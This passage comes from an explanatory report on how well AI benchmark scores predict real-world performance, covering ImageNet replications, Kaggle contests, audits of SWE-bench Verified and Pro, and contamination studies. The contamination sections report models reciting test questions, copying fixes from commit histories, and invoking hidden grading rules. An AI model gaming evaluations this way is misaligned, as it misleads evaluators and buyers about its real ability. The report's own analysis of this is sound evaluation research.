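| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Newer models tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests than older models did. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.7. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old tests, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from.

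Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. From the same pool of correctly labeled pictures, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test that differed in how readily annotators had matched each picture to its category. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least annotator agreement and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in how the team had matched new pictures to old ones. Correcting for it left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. Another possible cause, cited by Anzaku (2024) in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, is that the two sets differ in how many pictures could fairly have more than one label.

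There could still be some overfitting. If it had raised all the scores by the same amount, Recht and colleagues could not have distinguished it from the effect of harder pictures in the new test. A ranking is also easy to preserve when the models' accuracy ranges from 21% to 83%. The old leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them on the old test and they scored the same on the new one. A buyer choosing among the best few models would have learned little from either test.

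The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a more extreme replication using ImageNot, a dataset that Hardt's group made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size and number of categories. The group chose images from a noisy web crawl by matching words in their captions. Popular model designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by the same relative amount. But the researchers trained every design from scratch on ImageNot before testing it. The result shows that a design that does well on one dataset also does well on another, which is weaker than showing that a finished model will keep its rank on unfamiliar work.

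### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, avoids the problem of harder questions by randomly splitting each test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants answer every question without knowing which part it belongs to. During the competition they see only their score on the public part, and the private part decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

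In 34 of the competitions, the score was accuracy. Public and private accuracy agreed closely in all but one, whose organizers confirmed that they had not split the data properly at random. The researchers also looked at the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, where overfitting should be worst. In two of the four largest competitions, the public and private scores of these submissions differed by about one point, with the public score higher in one and lower in the other. Many gaps were larger than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, so there may have been some overfitting, but its effect was small.

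One exception is a contest to detect the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in which the team leading the public ranking fell to eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to the team's semi-automatic tuning of its settings to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, finds that public and private scores generally move together over a competition, though both can vary considerably.

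Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because many entries have nearly equal scores and a little noise can reorder them without any overfitting. Their study therefore supports the claim that scores stay reliable when a test gets a lot of attention, at least when entrants see only scores. It supports the same claim about rankings less directly. The study isolates the effect of feedback very well, since the public and private questions are otherwise alike. But both sets of questions belong to the same contest, so the study doesn't compare famous tests with obscure ones. It also measures accuracy on more questions of the same kind rather than usefulness at work.

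### The weakness of small tests

A private test that a few people wrote for their own use may have only 50 questions. In the earlier example, capability had a spread of 5 points across models and test-specific gains a spread of 4, and a headline test with 500 questions had a correlation of 0.74 with capability. An obscure test with no gains at all but only 50 questions has a sampling error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 points. Its correlation with capability is

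r = 5 / √(25 + 42) ≈ 0.61

so the inflated headline test is the better predictor. The obscure test catches up when its sampling variance equals the headline test's variance from gains and sampling combined, which is 16 + 4.2 = 20.2. With n questions the sampling variance is 2,100 / n, so the two break even at 2,100 / 20.2, or about 104 questions.

The answer depends heavily on how unequal the gains are.

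| Spread of gains (points) | Headline test's correlation with capability | Questions a clean test needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 104 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 52 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 31 |

The number of questions the clean test needs also depends on which models gain more. With a spread of 4 points, it needs about 250 questions if the more capable models gain more (a correlation of 0.5 between gain and capability), but only about 47 if the weaker models do (a correlation of -0.5).

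This calculation somewhat underestimates small tests, because it treats each model's luck as independent. When all the models answer the same questions, a run of hard ones lowers every score without changing the ranking. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.46, the lower of the two figures that Yang and Chen measured, the 50-question test reaches 0.72 against the headline test's 0.76, and it would need about 62 questions to match the headline test. A short obscure test can therefore be useful, but only if it is free of gains and the famous test has large, uneven ones.

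Small tests are especially poor at distinguishing models of similar ability. Hardt stresses in his book that the number of questions needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. If two models score around 70% and the random errors in their scores are independent, a gap must be about 18 points to be statistically significant on 50 questions and about 6 points on 500. A gap of 2 points would need roughly 4,000 questions.

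Readers can mistake this noise for proof that a famous leaderboard is wrong. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a benchmark for ranking search results, with 5,793 public queries and a private set of only 45. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the private queries, using the benchmark's own relevance labels, the top public entry came third or fourth on average, depending on the scoring rule. A test with 45 queries is about 11 times as noisy as one with 5,793, and that alone can move a leader out of first place when several entries are close, so the lower private rank isn't enough to show that the leader gamed the public ranking.

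### Undetected errors and selective memory

Obscure tests also get less scrutiny. FutureHouse had a reason to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because so many people were quoting its scores. An obscure test could have just as many wrong answers without anyone noticing. Random mistakes may not matter much for rankings. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports a proof that, when annotators are unreliable, a benchmark ranks models best if they label more items once each instead of labeling fewer items repeatedly. Systematic mistakes are worse because adding questions doesn't fix them. For example, if a grader rejects a format that one developer's models tend to use, those models will rank too low. This argument rests on incentives, though, and showing that obscure tests contain more errors would require an audit of many of them.

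Selective memory can make obscure tests look better than they are. Suppose 20 of them each rank two new models at random. About ten will put the better model first, and their supporters will remember that these tests were right when the famous benchmarks were wrong. The others will be forgotten because nobody was following them. After three such comparisons, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 20 has been right every time, and after five the chance is still 47%.

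A headline benchmark's bad predictions are harder to forget than an obscure test's, because its scores are in the launch announcement and critics will bring them up if the model disappoints. People therefore tend to compare the failures of a few famous tests with the successes of whichever obscure tests they happen to remember. A fair comparison would require naming the obscure test before the models came out and counting every prediction it made.

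### Why language models may be different

ImageNet competitors all trained on the same images, so a higher score had to come from a better method or from adaptive overfitting, which turned out to be small. But language-model developers choose their own training data, which may include the test questions or practice tasks that resemble them.

Training on similar tasks doesn't depend on feedback from the test. A developer could write 10,000 competition mathematics problems, train on them and run AIME once, and the Ladder would do nothing to limit the gain. Rebuilding the test as Recht and colleagues did might not reveal the training either, because the model would do equally well on fresh problems of the same kind. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are therefore good evidence against one way attention could spoil a test, but they provide little evidence about training on similar tasks, which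 is the bigger worry for language models.

Hardt largely accepts this, and compares models to students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees. A worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test", in which case even the ranking is wrong. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. But the tester must be able to train the models, and the tested models would differ slightly from the ones on sale.

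Hardt warns that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the best ones. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's ranks on two tasks. Model A beats model B on the first task and B beats A on the second, so they tie. Then model C is added, and it comes last on the first task but between B and A on the second. A's average rank worsens from 1.5 to 2 while B's stays at 1.5, so B wins, although neither model has changed. Averaging raw scores avoids this, but it gives the most influence to the tasks with the widest spread of scores.

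Quanta Magazine introduced its October 2026 interview with Hardt by summarizing his view that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His defense of famous tests is strongest for the image classifiers of the 2010s, and he doesn't assume that the benchmark tables in today's model launches deserve the same trust.

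## The case that resemblance to real use matters more than fame

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies mostly checked scores against more questions of the same kind. People choosing a model for work want to know how it will do on their own tasks, which may be quite different. A third group of critics thinks a test's predictive value depends less on its fame than on how closely its tasks, users, tools and scoring match the setting where people will use the model. In their view, obscurity helps only when the test also matches the intended use, as AssetOpsBench might for a maintenance company.

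In the earlier formula, r was the correlation between a test's score and capability at the test's own kind of task. Let q be the correlation between that capability and performance at the buyer's work. If gains and noise are unrelated to the work, the score's correlation with performance there is r × q. With 500 questions, r was 0.74 for the headline test with unequal gains and 0.93 for a low-profile test without gains. Suppose the headline test's tasks are close to the buyer's work (q = 0.9) and the low-profile test's are not (q = 0.6). The products are 0.67 and 0.56, so the headline test predicts performance better despite its inflated scores. The low-profile test would need a q of about 0.72 to match it.

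These values of q are invented. If one general capability drives performance on everything, q will be high for every test and resemblance will hardly matter. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks whose rankings correlated with one another at 0.32 to 0.85, which suggests that q can differ a lot.

### Construct validity and external validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests, so a good BBQ score may mostly show that a model reasons well. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report at launch. This problem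 would exist even if no developer had ever tried to raise a model's BBQ score.

*External validity* is the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that evaluators need to state what population or process of interaction an evaluation represents and why that suits the intended use.

Coding benchmarks often don't resemble real use. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examined 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an AI agent in programming tools from JetBrains, the researchers' employer. In sessions with at least three messages, well under half of the messages asked for a bug fix or a new feature. Engineers also asked the agent to explain code, make plans and review changes. But bug fixes and new features make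 up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. The benchmark could measure an agent's skill at those tasks accurately and still not show which agent the engineers would find most useful.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and recorded how each defined, built and scored its test.

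Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used artificial ones for at least part of the test. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

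Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability they are testing, keep unrelated skills such as formatting out of the score, and choose questions that represent the whole task. They also recommend that designers disclose the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyze errors, and explain why the test is relevant to real applications. AIME is an example of why the choice of questions matters. Students sit the exam without calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

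The review documents common practice, but it doesn't test whether benchmarks that follow the advice predict real-world behavior better. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

### From ImageNet to practical images

An older study of image classifiers comes closer to testing the effect of resemblance. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, trained each one further on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes, and tested it on images held out from that training. The table gives the results for models above 70% on ImageNet. The last column shows the gain in the practical score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet.

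| Practical task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals in wildlife-camera pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

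On four of the six tasks, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did little or no better. Earlier research had found steady gains across a similar range of models on 12 datasets of web images. Fang and colleagues repeated that comparison on one of those datasets, CIFAR-10, and again found a strong correlation with ImageNet accuracy.

This contrast helps to separate resemblance from contamination. ImageNet scores predicted performance on other web pictures, including CIFAR-10, but mostly failed to predict it on images from clinics, farms and satellites. The ImageNot result fits this pattern, because those pictures also came from the web. If the models had gotten their ImageNet scores by memorizing test pictures, the scores should have been poor predictors for CIFAR-10 too.

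Fang and colleagues considered other explanations. Most models scored above 99% on the satellite task, which left little room to improve. The eye-disease task still had room, since more training data and more varied versions of the images raised scores when newer model designs did not. The number of categories, the amount of training data and the size of the models didn't explain the difference either.

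For four of the six tasks, a model's average rank on the other practical datasets was a better predictor than its ImageNet rank, which is fairly direct support for preferring practical tests to a famous one. But skin lesions don't look much like cassava leaves, so the practical datasets must share something less obvious than appearance. Judging resemblance to ImageNet by eye would also have been misleading for two of the tasks. Protein slides look nothing like ImageNet pictures but showed the largest gain, while cassava leaves appear in ordinary photographs and showed almost none.

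Leaving out the weaker models also lowers the correlations. Across all 19 models, the trends looked strong, so ImageNet could still separate poor models from good ones. Stevens (2025) found the same pattern in *BioBench*, with 46 newer models and nine ecology tasks. The rank correlation with ImageNet was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among models scoring above 75% on ImageNet, though the 95% interval for the 0.42 ran from 0.15 to 0.65. Researchers in both studies did some training for each task, which most buyers of language models never do. Fang and colleagues retrained the models, while Stevens left them unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their output.

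### What an average can hide

A test can have realistic tasks but score them in a way that doesn't match the user's needs. Most benchmarks report average accuracy, but a company that automates a process may need the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and to pass a set, a model has to answer all four correctly on each of four tries.

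The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but passed only 85.8% of full sets on average. Small differences between models also grew on full sets, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 points (63.0% against 92.4%), compared with 6.6 points on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%).

If Astra's errors fell at random, its 97.8% average accuracy would give it about a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of answering correctly 16 times in a row. It scored 92.4% because it tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. A buyer can work around a task the model always fails more easily than one it fails unpredictably, and average accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

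The order of the models barely changed, however. The rankings of all 18 by single-try accuracy and on full sets have a correlation of about 0.995. The average doesn't show how far a user can trust a model, but here it hardly affects which model to choose. The choice of tasks made more difference. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' index but came ninth on this test, where visual errors account for 73% of wrong answers.

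Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so these failure rates are not forecasts of everyday use. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got, and the study did not measure how consistent people are.

Averages can also hide poor results for some users. If a model is right 98% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 68% of the time for the rest, its average is still 95%. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* warns that this can happen to minority populations and novice users. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with tasks, where one kind of failure makes an agent much less useful even as its overall score rises.

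### Building a test from one's own work

People who hold this view often advise companies to write their own tests. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) suggests picking five to ten jobs that developers do every day and running competing models on them with the company's own tools and instructions. It also recommends repeating the tests whenever a model or tool changes, and using public scores only to rule out weak models. Ten tasks can show how a model fails, but they are too few to rank close competitors. At pass rates around 70%, the gap between two models would have to be about 40 points to be statistically significant.

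*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a Meta benchmark of 132 coding tasks, each starting with a request that a Meta developer had typed to an AI assistant. The most common language is Hack, while the original SWE-bench uses only Python. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks, with the top three about a point apart. Giving the agent notes on Meta's code raised its solve rate by 6.4 points when it had a basic set of tools, but didn't help when it had an advanced set. Jha and colleagues did not check whether Harvest scores predicted how well the models served developers afterward.

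Another team at Meta did check a test against what users later did. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) had new versions of a chat assistant answer 4,832 fixed examples. A classifier estimated how likely each reply was to bring the user back within six hours, and a formula fitted to past experiments converted these estimates into a predicted change in engagement. The team then froze the formula and compared its predictions with 113 results from eight later experiments on real users. The formula never predicted a change in the wrong direction, and it scored 81.1% on F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that were predicted.

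On the same 113 results, the classifier's raw score reached only 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times. Both methods used the same examples, so the better predictions came from fitting the test to past outcomes. The advantage was much smaller, 82.9% to 75.8%, on an earlier set of 286 results that included development data. Engagement is also a poor measure of quality, since a user may come back because the first answer was wrong.

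How well a realistic test predicts real use can depend on how it is scored. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks AI code-review tools by experts' answers on 50 proposed code changes, and also by how developers responded to the tools' comments on more than 500,000. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 on precision, the share of a tool's comments that were worthwhile, but -0.05 on F1, which also counts the problems a tool missed. The reported significance level implies that only about 11 tools were compared, so both figures are uncertain. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's teams found that their in-house tests, which replay recorded coding sessions, didn't perfectly predict results with users, so they also ran live experiments.

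### Objections

Realistic tests cost more. Reiter writes in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that researchers often run HumanEval, a set of simpler coding problems, because SWE-bench is complicated and expensive. The extra realism may also have little effect on results. When Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into several messages, as a real user might, the cost roughly doubled but solve rates did not change consistently.

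Many in-house tests depend on private data. Meta cannot release Harvest because it contains the company's source code, so outsiders can't check it for mistakes as FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam. Private samples can also be unrepresentative. To grade answers automatically, Jha and colleagues left out requests that software tests can't check, such as explaining code. They also left out conversations with more than one request, yet about half of the JetBrains sessions had several messages.

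A realistic test also goes out of date. Some of Meta's programming tools expire after 30 to 365 days, so the company has to keep rebuilding Harvest with new tasks. This makes it harder to compare scores from different years. Users may also bring harder problems to a better model. A deployment simulation has the same weakness, because it replays conversations that people had with an older model.

Organizations also cannot easily compare their results. Three public collections of coding sessions differed visibly from the JetBrains sessions and from one another in what users asked for and in what order. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone. A company without enough data or staff to write its own test must rely on someone else's, and a field trial would cost it even more than writing a test.

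The theory is also hard to disprove if its supporters decide what counts as resemblance after seeing the results. Slinko and colleagues offer a measure that could be fixed in advance. It scores how closely a benchmark matches users' sessions in length, type of request and order, on a scale from 0 to 100. They raised their modified benchmark's score from 59.6 to 77.8 by adding questions about the code, but they didn't test whether the closer match helped it predict how useful the agents were.

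## How far scores and rankings hold up on new or hidden questions

The three views disagree first about how large test-specific gains are, and whether they differ enough between models to change the ranking. Researchers can check both by comparing scores on a well-known test with scores on new or hidden questions. Such comparisons found little overfitting in the older studies of image classifiers and Kaggle contests, but that result may not apply to language models, because their developers choose their own training data.

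In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues published GSM1k, an early check on language models. Its newly written problems imitate those in GSM8K, a famous set of grade-school arithmetic problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists a drop in accuracy on such a replica among the established signs that a model has seen the original.

Rewriting a test with new questions of the same kind mainly detects memorization of the original questions, because practice on similar problems raises scores on both versions. Changing the task can reveal the effects of practice, but the new task may also be harder, so a lower score could come from the added difficulty or from the loss of the advantage that practice gave.

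If a model does equally well on public and hidden coding problems, its public score probably wasn't inflated, but programmers may still not want its code. The results below are therefore only indirect evidence of how models perform in real use.

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Software tests that the model can't see then check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else. Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this smaller set as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software issues.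 Developers soon regularly reported scores on it when announcing new models.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. For example, one problem's tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

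The 59.4% applies only to the problems the auditors picked, which were ones that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. This is only a rough estimate of the test-specific gain, because the model may have guessed some of the 31 correctly, and memory may also have helped with ordinary problems.

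OpenAI looked for contamination elsewhere by having GPT-5 question three models about every problem, over 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case Gemini did this when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking, but OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases.

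OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development, and stopped reporting them. The audit is strong evidence against the scores but only weak evidence against the ranking, because OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had memorized or how the models would rank without those problems. All three companies' models had seen some of the problems, so the resulting gains may have been similar enough to leave the order unchanged.

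Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Some of the tests are also too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened them and found that one in five "solved" patches is wrong. Even a correct patch may not be usable, since METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches.

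### The recommended successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

By then the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final judgments, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

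The top model's score of 80.3% seems too high given these audits. The engineers named lenient tests, which make a task too easy, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. But about 25% of the tasks have faults that should make them hard to pass, so a model that had no access to the solutions would struggle to score much above 75%. Perhaps the engineers were too severe, or the top model guessed well. It may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied them from the projects' commit histories, the public records of past changes.

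OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, because tasks taken from project histories tend to have tests that don't match their descriptions. It did not name a third benchmark.

### New and altered coding tasks

DeepSWE, which came out in spring 2026, consists of newly written tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that it changed the familiar order of models. Scores for leading developers' models fell within a 30-point range on SWE-bench Pro but spanned 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% to zero. VentureBeat suggests that contamination may have inflated such models' scores on older tests. But DeepSWE's tasks are also long and hard, so a weak model could score zero on them even if contamination hadn't raised its earlier scores.

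The coding company Cognition replaced its benchmark in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives six models' scores on the old and new versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 2 | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 3 | 6 |
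| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 5 | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 6 | 5 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.66. The lower four models had been within three points of one another on the old version, so their order on it meant little. The gaps between models changed more than their order. GPT-6 Astra's lead over SWE-2 grew from 3.3 points to 18.9, perhaps partly because SWE-2 had benefited most from gains specific to the old test. But Cognition also raised the standard for passing and enlarged the tasks, whose reference solutions now change 89% more lines of code. If SWE-2 does poorly on large changes, it would have dropped just as far without any test-specific gain.

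MaxxBench controls for this better because it makes small changes to existing tasks. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo built it by taking 89 tasks from DeepSWE and changing the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

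The order held, although with two models only one pair could have reversed. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, which could easily be chance on 89 tasks. The losses suggest a large gain from familiarity, and by this estimate the two models had gained about equally. DeepSWE was only months old but had already become a headline benchmark. The altered tasks may still be somewhat harder than the originals. Running a model from before DeepSWE's release would help test this, since it could not have trained on the tasks. If it lost 13 points too, familiarity would not be the cause.

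*SWE-Touch* (2026) keeps the tasks from SWE-bench Verified but adds a simulated user who edits the code while the agent is working, in a way that conflicts with the solution. Nine models lost 7.7 points on average, with individual losses from 1.3 to 16.5, and the ranking changed substantially. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end. These losses reflect a skill that the original test doesn't measure, noticing and handling someone else's changes, so the new ranking is better evidence that resemblance to real use matters than that attention to the benchmark had distorted the old ranking.

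### Models that recite the test

Qin and colleagues call contamination "benchleaking", to distinguish it from "benchmaxxing", where a developer trains on similar questions or tunes a model to the format. They see signs of both in Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, the model mentioned grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one task. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model might sometimes guess a sensible rule. But Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker had earlier reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following a remembered rule even after they edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as guesswork.

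The clearest evidence concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to be assistants. A tester usually gives a base model a few solved examples and one test question, then stops it after the answer. Qin and colleagues instead let the model continue, which leads it to write more questions in the same format, and checked whether these were real questions from the same test set. They counted a question as leaked only if it was absent from the prompt and the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. They allowed differences in capitalization and spacing, but not paraphrases.

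This test covered four base models and 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, together with the reference solutions. In one run it wrote the next four problems in order and kept a spelling mistake from the original. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 80% of GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo reproduced 74% of HumanEval, DeepSeek's model 9% and Tencent's Hy3 7%.

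The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Usual average | Average with no credit for leaked questions | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 1 | 4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 4 | 2 |

ERNIE falls from first to last, and the correlation between the two rankings is -0.8. This is the largest change of order in any of these studies, but the method exaggerates it. A model gets no credit for questions it can recite, even though it might also have been able to solve them, so its score is a lower bound on its ability. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but it had recited all but 19.9% of the questions, so its maximum possible score was 19.9%. It answered about 86% of the remaining questions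 correctly (17.2 / 19.9), which is slightly better than the other three models did on the whole test.

If ERNIE had done as well on the questions it recited as on the rest of each benchmark, its average would be about 84, still the highest of the four. This figure is probably too high, because ERNIE may also have memorized questions it didn't recite, and only six HumanEval problems are left to judge it by. Its fair average is probably between 69 and 84, which could put it anywhere from first to fourth.

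Memorization seems to have helped ERNIE on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the questions it had recited, but only 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the full set, so leaked questions could account for all of ERNIE's eight-point lead there.

The method can also deduct too much or too little. WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that sees one can write the other without having memorized it. Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage but still deduct them, and these deductions make up over a third of the small losses by DeepSeek and Hy3. The method can deduct too little when a model has trained on the test but recites none of it.

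The four models are base models, which few customers use directly, and each comes from a different Chinese developer that publishes it for others to build on. The study is strong evidence that test-specific gains can be very uneven. Through its questioning, OpenAI also found memorized questions in products from three leading American companies, but there is no comparable estimate of how uneven their gains are.

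### The US government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek had reported that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old, on tests the company chose. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Secrecy can't explain all of the six-month difference, so the difference can't be taken as the size of DeepSeek's test-specific gains. Only two of CAISI's nine tests used held-out questions: an edition of the abstract puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on the puzzles and 16 on PortBench. It also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges, but was slightly ahead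 on the three public mathematics tests. The model's weak results were on tests that its developer had not reported, both secret and public.

The size of the lag also depends on how CAISI combined the results. Its statistical model, adapted from school testing, gives each AI model an ability rating and each question a difficulty rating, and uses the difference to calculate the chance of a right answer. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 at 800 and Opus 4.6 at 999, on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. It weighted five subjects equally, and the benchmarks equally within each subject. Giving mathematics more weight would shorten the lag. If DeepSeek V4's rating is based on the nine tests in the results table, the two held-out tests account for 30% of the weight and the hacking test for another 20%.

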